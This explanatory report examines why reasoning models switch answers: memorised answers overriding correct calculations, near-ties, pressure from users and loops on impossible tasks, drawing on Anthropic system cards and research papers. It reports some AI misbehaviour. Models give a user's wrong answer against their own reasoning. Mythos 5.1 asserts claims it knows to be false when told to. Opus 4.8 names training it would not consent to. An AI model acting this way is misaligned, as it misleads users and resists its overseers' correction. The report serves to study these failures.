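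Memory may also explain the first 48 better than the later ones, which the earlier 48s could have helped to produce. Each 48 the model writes, including the one in its complaint "I keep writing 48", becomes part of its input, and Garcia's experiments showed that some models readily repeat an answer that is already in the text.

### From memorised answers to memorised sequences

In April 2026, Anthropic broadened its explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It had again found answer thrashing in training transcripts, but the labels weren't always wrong. In some cases, the model kept writing one variable name in code while stating that it meant to write another. Anthropic concluded that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour, not only memorised answers.

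In a hypothetical case, a program needs a variable called `total_price`, but similar code in the model's training data nearly always uses `total_cost` at that point. If the familiar sequence influences the output more than the instructions do, the model may write `total_cost`, detect the mismatch in its own text, and try again under almost the same conditions.

The same conflict could produce either a brief slip or a long run of failed attempts. Suppose the model writes the memorised word on 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. It would then fail nine times on average before succeeding, and in about 12% of cases it would fail at least 20 times in a row ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Real attempts aren't independent, though, because each failure changes the text that the model continues from.

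In most of the Mythos Preview cases, unlike the triangle problem, the model recovered and gave the correct output in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned a blank answer, such as an empty list. Scoring only final answers would therefore miss most of this behaviour. The variable names also show that answer thrashing doesn't always involve an answer change, since a variable name needn't answer any question.

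Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of the Mythos Preview training transcripts. It was about 70% less frequent than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic doesn't expect it to occur at an appreciable rate in real use.

In 2026, early prototypes of an Anthropic safeguard led to repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes this as "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. According to the card, the company developed the safeguard to limit the model's help with building other language models, and the initial version altered the model's capabilities while it was running. The version Anthropic launched caused no increase in apparent distress, and the company later switched to forwarding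 requests for such help to a less capable model.

In the prototypes, the interference came from outside the reasoning by design. They suggest that a model can show this pattern without a wrong label or a memorised answer. The comparison is loose, though, because the system card includes no transcript of the failures or description of the answers or words the model was trying to write.

### Emotion readings during answer thrashing

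Anthropic also measured how strongly the models' internal activity matched representations of emotion concepts. For Mythos Preview, it averaged the results over 40 examples of answer thrashing. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it kept failing, and returned to their usual level when it recovered. The representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern.

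The rise at the first wrong answer might mean that the model registers the mismatch as soon as it appears. But Anthropic cautions in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the readings also respond to the wording of the text. The text of these episodes is often angry. The readings are also averaged over 40 examples, so they don't show whether every episode followed the same course.

Activity in emotion features is a poor way to identify overrides. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many long traces that expressed no distress. If the rate of answer thrashing was about 0.03%, thrashing can account for at most about one in fifteen of those episodes. A feature for frustration was active in some cases of answer thrashing, but it was also active when the model tried to evaluate an integral and kept arriving at I = I, where the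 method made no progress and there was no competing answer.

Whether answer thrashing matters for the model's own sake is disputed. In an interview before its release, Opus 4.6 described it as a plausible candidate for a bad experience, if it has experiences at all, because the model works out what is right and something else compels it to do otherwise. When asked what it would not consent to, Opus 4.8 named training on tasks known to be broken that might cause distress or change its values. The counterargument is that neither angry text nor a model's account of itself establishes that it feels anything. Anthropic is uncertain whether welfare applies to its models. It notes that treating emotional text as a sign of welfare assumes that the text reflects the states of whatever might be having the experience, and that those states matter roughly as they would in a human. Readings of the model's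 internal representations don't settle the question either, because Anthropic has evidence that the representations influence behaviour but not that they involve feeling.

The signs of distress have a practical use whatever the answer is. Anthropic sometimes used them during the training of Mythos Preview to find and fix badly framed tasks. Similarly, developers might find a wrong label by noticing that a model repeatedly derives one answer and submits another.

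### Switching because two answers seem equally good

Later system cards describe transcripts that look like answer thrashing but have a different cause. In one transcript, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its answer 30 times before choosing one. If it switched only between these two, 29 of the changes were reversions.

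The text contains the same capital letters and cries of frustration as the triangle transcript, but here the model gave reasons for both answers: 2/5 used more of the information in the problem, while 1/3 made the problem well posed. At one point it gave odds of about 50-50, and it never described either answer as a slip. A near-tie, in which a small shift in the argument is enough to change the leading answer, explains this better than an override does.

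Opus 4.8 did something similar when it had to decide which network names a program should treat as local. In the published extracts, it declared its choice "FINAL" four times. It considered adding one more name but ended with the choice it had first called final, which it had justified by how the Firefox browser behaves. A design decision like this may have no single correct answer, so the model had no result that could settle the choice.

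Anthropic tracks this behaviour separately, as sustained uncertainty. A transcript qualifies if it contains at least ten "answer reversions", where the model commits to an answer and then changes it. This term is broader than reversion as defined here, since a transcript in which the model moved through eleven different answers without returning to any of them would also qualify.

Sustained uncertainty was far more common than answer thrashing. It affected more than 10% of the sampled transcripts early in the later training stages of Opus 4.8, and up to 4% for Opus 5, compared with a rate of 0.01% for answer thrashing in Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated these rates in different ways, so they can't be compared precisely. But the gap is so large that memorised answers probably explain only a small part of the heavy switching in Claude's training.

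The rate for Opus 4.8 fell as training went on. Nothing in the training penalised the model for expressing uncertainty, so Anthropic believes it really became less uncertain.

The newest models seem to have brought no major change. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during training than other recent models. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the welfare assessment of the next version, released in November, contained few surprises.

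### Memory and reasoning in other tasks

A memorised answer can also replace a model's own solution without any visible struggle. Anthropic found an example when it checked whether Mythos Preview had memorised parts of SWE-bench, a family of tests in which models fix real problems in open-source software. On one problem, the model derived, built and tested its own solution. At the end, it seemed to recall the reference solution, and it submitted code with exactly the same helper functions as the reference.

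Here the remembered solution was correct, so testing accuracy would not reveal the override. Overrides show up mainly when the remembered answer is wrong, as with the 48. Counting wrong answers that follow sound reasoning will therefore underestimate how often a remembered answer replaces a reasoned one.

To estimate how much memorisation had helped on SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each submitted solution with the reference and assign a probability that the code was memorised. Identical comments counted as evidence, and so did identical code that could have been written another way. Anthropic then removed every problem where this probability was above a chosen threshold for any of three Claude models. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8–15% of each test and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

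Memorisation therefore wasn't the main reason for the higher scores. But the check can't show how often memory replaced reasoning, because a memorised solution looks the same whether the model recalled it at once or only after finding a different one. Someone would have to read the traces to tell these cases apart.

An answer in the training data doesn't always override a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers, appeared in Mythos Preview's training text. Anthropic then altered 100 questions so that the correct answer changed, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. If the model had relied on memory, it should often have given the old answers and scored lower. It scored higher on the altered questions, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview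 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

The altered questions may have been slightly easier, so this doesn't rule out some interference from memory. Still, it suggests that an answer that merely appears in the training text competes less strongly than one that training has rewarded. That would fit the triangle problem, where training had directly reinforced 48 as the answer.

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2026) studies the competition more directly. It notes that the final answers of reasoning models sometimes contradict their reasoning traces, and proposes that reasoning and memory both contribute to the answer. Its experiments planted misleading cues in the reasoning, corrupted the answers that the models could retrieve from memory, or did both. Each kind of interference could affect the final answer. Which had more influence depended on the subject, the size of the model, and whether the model had learned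 to reason by reinforcement learning or from another model's traces.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates why some Qwen 2.5 models improve on mathematics tests even when their training rewards are wrong, and attributes much of the improvement to memorised test answers. According to the paper, certain middle layers trigger recall of a memorised solution, and later layers adapt the model's internal state to it. Strengthening or weakening parts of this circuit raised or lowered the performance that came from memorised material. This is stronger evidence about causes than the attribution graph for the triangle problem, because the experimenters changed the circuit and observed the effect. But the models were much smaller, and a circuit that retrieves answers need not be the one that overrides a finished calculation.

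### Correct reasoning and a wrong answer under pressure

The competing answer can also come from the user. For example, a model may work out that a train arrives at 11:05 but give the 10:55 that the user suggested in the prompt. In about 84% of such cases in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the correct option was still the most probable just before the model wrote its answer.

In most of these cases, this figure makes it unlikely that the correct answer was lost during the reasoning. An experimenter who elicited an answer at that point and recorded the most probable option would have found the correct one. The elicited answers might therefore show no change, even though the user received a wrong answer. Forced answer completion can miss this kind of override unless the experimenter also compares the last elicited answer with the one the user receives.

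A model can write a wrong option even when the correct one was the most probable, in at least two ways. With random sampling, it will sometimes pick an option with a probability of 40% over one with 60%. It may also write other words before it names an option. If the reply opens with "You're right", those words become part of the input and make the user's answer a more likely continuation. The last elicited answer would then be correct, and the change would happen within the reply.

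In the remaining 16% or so, the correct option was no longer the leading one before the answer began. The pressure may have affected these cases earlier, while the model was writing its trace, without causing an error in the text.

A model that gives the user's answer may be treating the user's claim as evidence, which is sometimes reasonable. For example, a user who is looking at the station's departure board may know about a delay. The override explanation applies when the model adopts the user's answer without any such reason. If the trace gave the user's better information as the reason for choosing 10:55, the change would be a revision.

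Recent models differ in how much they resist pressure. Anthropic's tests found almost no sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, in Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. This is a different situation because the model is following an instruction about what to say and may not have changed its answer.

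### When the intended symbol does not exist

In 2025, many users noticed that chatbots went into long loops when asked to show the seahorse emoji. A model would announce the emoji, produce a fish or a horse, write that this was wrong, and try again, sometimes dozens of times. The text looks very much like answer thrashing, but the model can't produce the right symbol however often it tries, because Unicode, the standard that defines these symbols, has no seahorse emoji.

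In an essay published that year, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Theia Vogel examined the loops. She found that several leading models consistently answered that the emoji exists. She then applied a technique called the logit lens to the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The technique translates the state of each layer into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. The middle layers seemed to combine the ideas of a seahorse and an emoji, just as they would for an emoji that exists. But the model's last step must choose a token from a fixed vocabulary, and no token matches that combination, so the model produces a similar one.

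The model can detect the error only after the wrong symbol has become part of its input. It can then output that a fish is not a seahorse, but its next attempt starts from the same internal combination and produces another substitute. Some models eventually write that a seahorse emoji doesn't exist, which ends the loop because it corrects the false assumption that caused it.

In the triangle problem, by contrast, the model wrote the correct answer several times, but another answer kept replacing it. In the seahorse case, no other symbol needs to compete with the intended one, because the fish is the closest symbol available. Both cases differ from verbatim looping, in which a model repeats the same text without trying to correct it.

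Similar episodes occur on impossible tasks that don't involve emoji. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an algebraic inequality that can't be proved, the model wrote several times that it was stuck, then fell back on a trivial special case and reworked that approach 56 times. In another test, a tool the model needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The readings for "desperate" rose in both cases, much as those for "outraged" did during answer thrashing.

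## Whether changing an answer improves accuracy, and how to tell the explanations apart

Answer changes should raise accuracy if most of them correct mistakes, and lower it if most replace correct answers with wrong ones. But the same model can make both kinds of change, and the overall effect on accuracy doesn't show why any particular answer changed, so explaining the changes requires different evidence.

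### Counting gains and losses

An answer change affects accuracy only if it moves a question from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The overall effect is the difference between the two:

$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{first-answer accuracy} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

Counting only the wrong answers a model corrects, or only the right answers it loses, can be accurate but misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right at first. With further reasoning, it corrects 80 of the 300 wrong answers and changes 50 of the 700 right ones to wrong ones. It ends with 730 right answers, a gain of 3 percentage points. Counting only corrections would show that the model fixed 27% of its mistakes, while counting only losses, as Lee and colleagues' definition of answer drift does, would show that it lost 50 right answers.

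The balance also depends on how many first answers are right. If $a$ is the share of right first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model rescues and $l$ the share of right answers that it loses, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,r - a\,l, \qquad \text{which is positive only if } a < \frac{r}{r+l}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.267 and $l$ is 0.071, so reconsidering improves accuracy if fewer than 79% of first answers are right. A model with the same two rates and 90% of its first answers right would lose almost 4 percentage points of accuracy.

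Real rates can be much more favourable. *REIN* (2026) describes a method in which a model reflects on a draft answer and can then decline to answer. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The net gain was 60 right answers, or 1.9 percentage points, provided that the 22 include any right drafts the model withheld. At these rates, reflection would improve accuracy if fewer than about 92% of drafts were already right.

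Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers gives the net effect of changes without classifying each one. In Kang and colleagues' data, accuracy rose in 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The largest fall, from 92.8% to 90.7%, was a net loss of seven correct answers across 332 traces. Answers may still have changed in the two combinations where accuracy stayed the same, because equal numbers of corrections and new errors cancel out.

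Kang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to correct more of their wrong answers. They trained two small models on sets of traces, varying the share that contained a correction of a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. The share made almost no difference: after a wrong answer, the next stated answer was right 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend, and each model's accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points.

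### Accuracy with and without a change of course

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* is the largest study of the question, covering more than a million traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. The model attempted every test problem eight times at each combination of 20 points in training and four sampling temperatures, which gave 723,200 traces. Another 320,000 came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics, with smaller sets from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

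A detector that requires both a phrase of reconsideration and a material change in the reasoning found a shift in 6.31% of traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of traces without one.

Pooling the three tasks accounts for about 11 of the 14 points in that gap. About 83% of this model's shifts occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, and the model solved almost none of those whether it shifted or not. Even if traces with a shift had been as accurate as the other traces on the same task, only about 5.2% of them would have been correct.

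The mathematics results avoid this problem:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.51% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.96% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

Hard problems could cause both the shifts and the wrong answers. Adjusting for the problem attempted reduced the gap from 18 to 8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18 to 5 for Llama, so difficulty explains at least half of the gap. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the appendix reports an adjusted gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B of about one point or less at each of the three lower temperatures, which is hard to reconcile with 8 points overall.

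The limit of 750 tokens may also have lowered the accuracy of traces with a shift, because a model that switches method may run out of tokens before finishing. Kang and colleagues found that a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 first stated an answer on the same benchmark after 2,241 tokens on average. The limit might also explain why DeepSeek-R1 got only about 53% of these problems right, when the newer version got 98.4%.

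These results suggest that repair is not a major source of accuracy in the models tested. They don't show that changing course makes a model lose correct answers, because the detector doesn't record which answer, if any, the model held before the shift. A model may instead be more likely to change course when an attempt is already failing.

The crossword results conflict. In one table, traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate than those without, which would support the repair explanation. In another, based on the same number of traces, they were 6.2 points less accurate. After adjusting for the problem, the estimated difference was +3.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

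### Training and uncertainty

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 31% to 35% during training, but shifts did not become more common or more helpful. This fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that training mainly improves first answers, and it does not support the idea that training works by teaching models to correct mistakes.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also searched for "Aha!" moments in a strict sense. The model had to have mostly failed the problem at every earlier stage of training, with few shifts, and its traces with a shift had to be more accurate than its traces overall. On mathematics at the highest temperature, 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and training stage met a lenient version of these conditions.

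Some of the 92 are probably due to chance. The model made only eight attempts per combination, so a single correct attempt that happened to contain a shift could be enough for a combination to be counted. In three of the published examples, only one of the eight attempts was correct, and it was also the only one that contained a shift.

If shifts were mostly fluctuation between answers that seem about equally good, they should be more common when the model is uncertain. The study measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

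$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, and a trace's score is the average of the measure over its tokens. A rise of one standard deviation in this score multiplied the odds of a shift by about 2.05 on crosswords, as the fluctuation explanation predicts, but by 0.58 on mathematics. This isn't a strong test of the explanation, because probability can be spread over several wordings of the next step even when they all lead to the same answer.

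Shifts weren't reliably useful when the model was uncertain either. Mathematics traces with a shift were less accurate than those without one, by 7.4 points in the most uncertain fifth of traces and by 22.9 points in the rest.

### Prompting a model to reconsider

In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer each question a second time, with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". This gives counts in both directions:

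| Task and model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50,574 | 23,500 | +8.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 2,156 | 1,309 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B | 27,106 | 36,439 | −4.2 |
| Crosswords, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,380 | 5,004 | +0.5 |
| Rush Hour, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 58 | +0.01 |

In the Qwen results on mathematics, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, while the Llama result was the reverse. In every row, the instruction was accompanied by changes in both directions. Even the gain of 8.4 points is a net figure that includes 23,500 answers that changed from right to wrong.

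A model that answers twice will sometimes change its answer by chance. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it goes from wrong to right with probability $(1-p)\,p$ and from right to wrong with probability $p\,(1-p)$. These are equal, so chance alone can't explain why Qwen2.5-1.5B went from wrong to right twice as often as from right to wrong. But the second attempt may have helped for reasons other than the instruction, such as giving the model another chance to finish within the token limit. A second attempt without the instruction would show how much the instruction contributed.

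The same control matters even more for the claim that prompting helps most when a model is uncertain. In an analysis of 464,000 pairs of attempts, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 15.4 points where its first attempt was among the most uncertain fifth, and 5.8 points elsewhere. Only 19.7% of the uncertain first attempts were right, compared with 35.9% of the rest. Presumably some of the wrong ones were on problems the model can often solve, and a fresh attempt at those would tend to go better with or without the instruction.

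The prompted changes also differ from most of the changes studied in this literature, because an experimenter caused them and they happened between two generations. They show that a model can be made to correct wrong answers or abandon right ones, but not how often it does so unprompted.

### How selecting traces by correctness distorts the comparison

Traces that contain an answer change can be much less accurate than the rest even when the changes help. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that the model also replaces 70 wrong answers with different wrong ones. It has then changed its answer on 200 questions:

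| Traces | Number | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an answer change | 200 | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) |
| Without one | 800 | 650 (81%) | 650 (81%) |

Changing answers raised accuracy because the model mostly reconsidered answers that were wrong to begin with. Changed answers were still correct less often than unchanged ones (40% against 81%), so comparing only the final answers makes changing look harmful. The same could be true of the mathematics results of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, which include no accuracy figure from before the shift.

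Looking only at correct traces or only at wrong ones is even more misleading. Every change in the 730 traces that end correctly is a rescue, while none of the 270 that end wrong contains one. A researcher who read only the correct traces would conclude that models repair their mistakes, and one who read only the wrong traces would conclude that they abandon correct answers.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of this kind of distortion. Let $C$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the trace has the property under study. The rate of the property among correct traces differs from its rate among all traces by

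$$\Delta = P(A=1 \mid C=1) - P(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

In the example, 20% of all traces contain an answer change, but only 11% of correct traces (80 of 730) do. The formula gives the same difference, $(0.08 - 0.20 \times 0.73)/0.73 \approx -0.09$. The distortion disappears only if the property is uncorrelated with correctness. That is unlikely for answer changes, because they partly determine whether the final answer is correct.

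Pan and Pan applied the formula to a different property. They edited a value in an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 passed this check on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved. All four models that made mistakes on the original problems had a higher pass rate on the ones they had solved than on the full set, although two of the differences could be due to chance.

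They describe two ways such a gap can arise. One is that hard problems make models both less accurate and less likely to pass the check. The number of editable steps in the problem, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of the gap for GLM-5.3.

The other arises when a model can reach a correct answer either by reasoning or from memory. If its reasoning is sound on half of all questions, it independently remembers the answer to half, and either is enough, three quarters of its answers will be correct. Among those correct answers, it remembers all of the ones where its reasoning was unsound, but only half of the ones where its reasoning was sound. Memory would seem to compensate for failed reasoning, although the two are unrelated. Pan and Pan didn't detect any such shortcuts in their main runs, so this effect remains theoretical there, but it would matter for any study of override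 that kept only correct answers.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compared how often correct and wrong traces backtracked at the same relative point. On the 2024 AIME, by one of its criteria, the rate in the last part of the trace was 4–5% for correct traces and 21–25% for wrong ones. Trace length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the wrong traces may still have come from harder problems. Backtracking alone didn't indicate failure, since 93–96% of the correct traces also contained it, and their first backtrack usually came earlier.

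A sounder method is to choose traces before knowing how they end, then continue each one several times from the same point. Zhou, Rong and Lin did this in their study of correct answers that models abandon.

### Five tests for the cause of a change

Net accuracy can't show why a model changed its answer. If the model briefly leaves an answer and then returns to it, the change counts as neither a gain nor a loss. If a remembered answer overrides the model's current one, the change counts as a rescue when the remembered answer happens to be right. The table lists five observations on which the explanations differ. The "old answer" is the one the model abandons.

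| Test | Repair | Fluctuation | Loss | Override | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text locate an error before the switch? | Yes, a real one | No | No, or only a supposed one | No | Partly: mostly with inserted errors |
| How soon does the old answer return? | It doesn't | Within a few steps | Not by the end | Sometimes repeatedly | Yes, but without checking the cause |
| Does the same wrong answer recur across samples? | No clear prediction | Yes, if two answers are nearly tied | Only if the problem invites one mistake | Yes | Yes for wrong answers in general, not for answer changes |
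| Can the answer be read before the reasoning starts? | No, the new answer must be worked out | Yes, the settled answer | No, the new answer comes from a later mistake | Yes, if the competing answer comes from memory | Yes in small models, and in one case of override |
| Does removing the competing source stop the change? | No | No | No | Yes | Partly: for answers in the text, not for answer thrashing |

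No published study appears to have applied all five tests to the same traces. Each test has exceptions, so a single result is rarely enough to tell the explanations apart.

The first test depends on what the model writes, but the reason a model gives for a change can differ from the actual cause. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, and finds that models sometimes answer the original problem instead. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model worked out −1, objected that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, although the correct result is 99. The model's objection to a supposed error suggests loss, but the false calculation that gives exactly the old answer suggests override.

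The pattern was weaker on newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have memorised. That supports memory as the source. However, a reversed problem often contains the original answer as one of its given numbers, so a model might instead have copied it from the prompt.

Timing is the easiest test to run because Datta and colleagues' count of transient flips already measures it. But timing alone can't distinguish fluctuation from the quick repair of a slip, such as the one in the pencil trace, so an analyst would have to combine it with the first test.

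The same data could provide a simpler version of the fourth test, since each trajectory starts with an answer given before any reasoning. If a trace reaches a different answer and then returns to the initial one without a reason in the text, the initial answer may have been competing all along. This would be weaker evidence than a probe or an attribution graph, because the initial answer may also be a guess that happens to match the final one.

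### Why a recurring wrong answer is not enough

A memorised wrong answer should turn up again and again when a model attempts the same problem afresh. But wrong answers recur for other reasons too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the collision index is

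$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five attempts at the pencil problem gave 59, 59, 59, 57 and 64, the index would be (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The index also rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems the model got wrong in both modes. This restriction matters because models make fewer mistakes when they reason, so the remaining mistakes might come from different problems.

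When a reasoning model gets a MATH-500 problem wrong twice, there is a roughly even chance that both wrong answers are the same. The 48 in Anthropic's triangle problem would need to recur more often than that to count as evidence of memory, and even then, the problem might just make that particular mistake likely.

Measuring how often a model returns to a wrong answer within one trace also requires a baseline. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) provides a suitable one by comparing how often a model repeats a wrong answer on its next attempt with how often that answer appears among 24 independent attempts. Suppose a model returns to the wrong answer 59 in 40% of traces. If 40% of independent attempts also give 59, the earlier 59 in the text does not explain the returns. If only 10% do, the earlier 59 is probably making the model more likely to give that answer again.

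### Removing the competing source

The last test is the most decisive for override because it changes the suspected cause. Garcia in effect ran this test for one source, an answer already written in the text, by testing models with and without a wrong closing line. The small model Phi-3-mini mostly followed the wrong line, as did the Qwen models. Anthropic hasn't reported an equivalent test for the remembered 48.

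For pressure from a user, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* comes close. Its experimenters asked a question, then challenged the model in eight further rounds with doubt, appeals to experts or wrong suggestions, and looked at the first round in which a correct answer turned wrong. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, they also ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off:

| Questions | Reasoning | Answers that turned wrong | Share of these where the reasoning was still right |
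|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

The paper concludes that reasoning creates the mismatch. Multiplying the columns shows that about 6% of MT-Consistency answers turned wrong against the model's own reasoning with reasoning on, compared with about 4% with it off. However, the total number that turned wrong was less than half as large with reasoning on. Some of the difference in mismatches may also come from the set-up, since a model that writes no separate trace has less opportunity to contradict one.

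Switching off the reasoning removes the answer that gets overridden but leaves the source of the competing answer. A direct test would repeat each question with a neutral message in place of the user's challenge and count how many answers still turned wrong. This would also help when the source is unclear. In one such case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" and the trace again concluded that option C was right, but the final answer was D, which the user hadn't suggested.

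The experimenters tried to correct override by regenerating final answers to match the trace. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, this made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. They attribute this to the trace, which by then also contained the wrong option that the user had been pushing.
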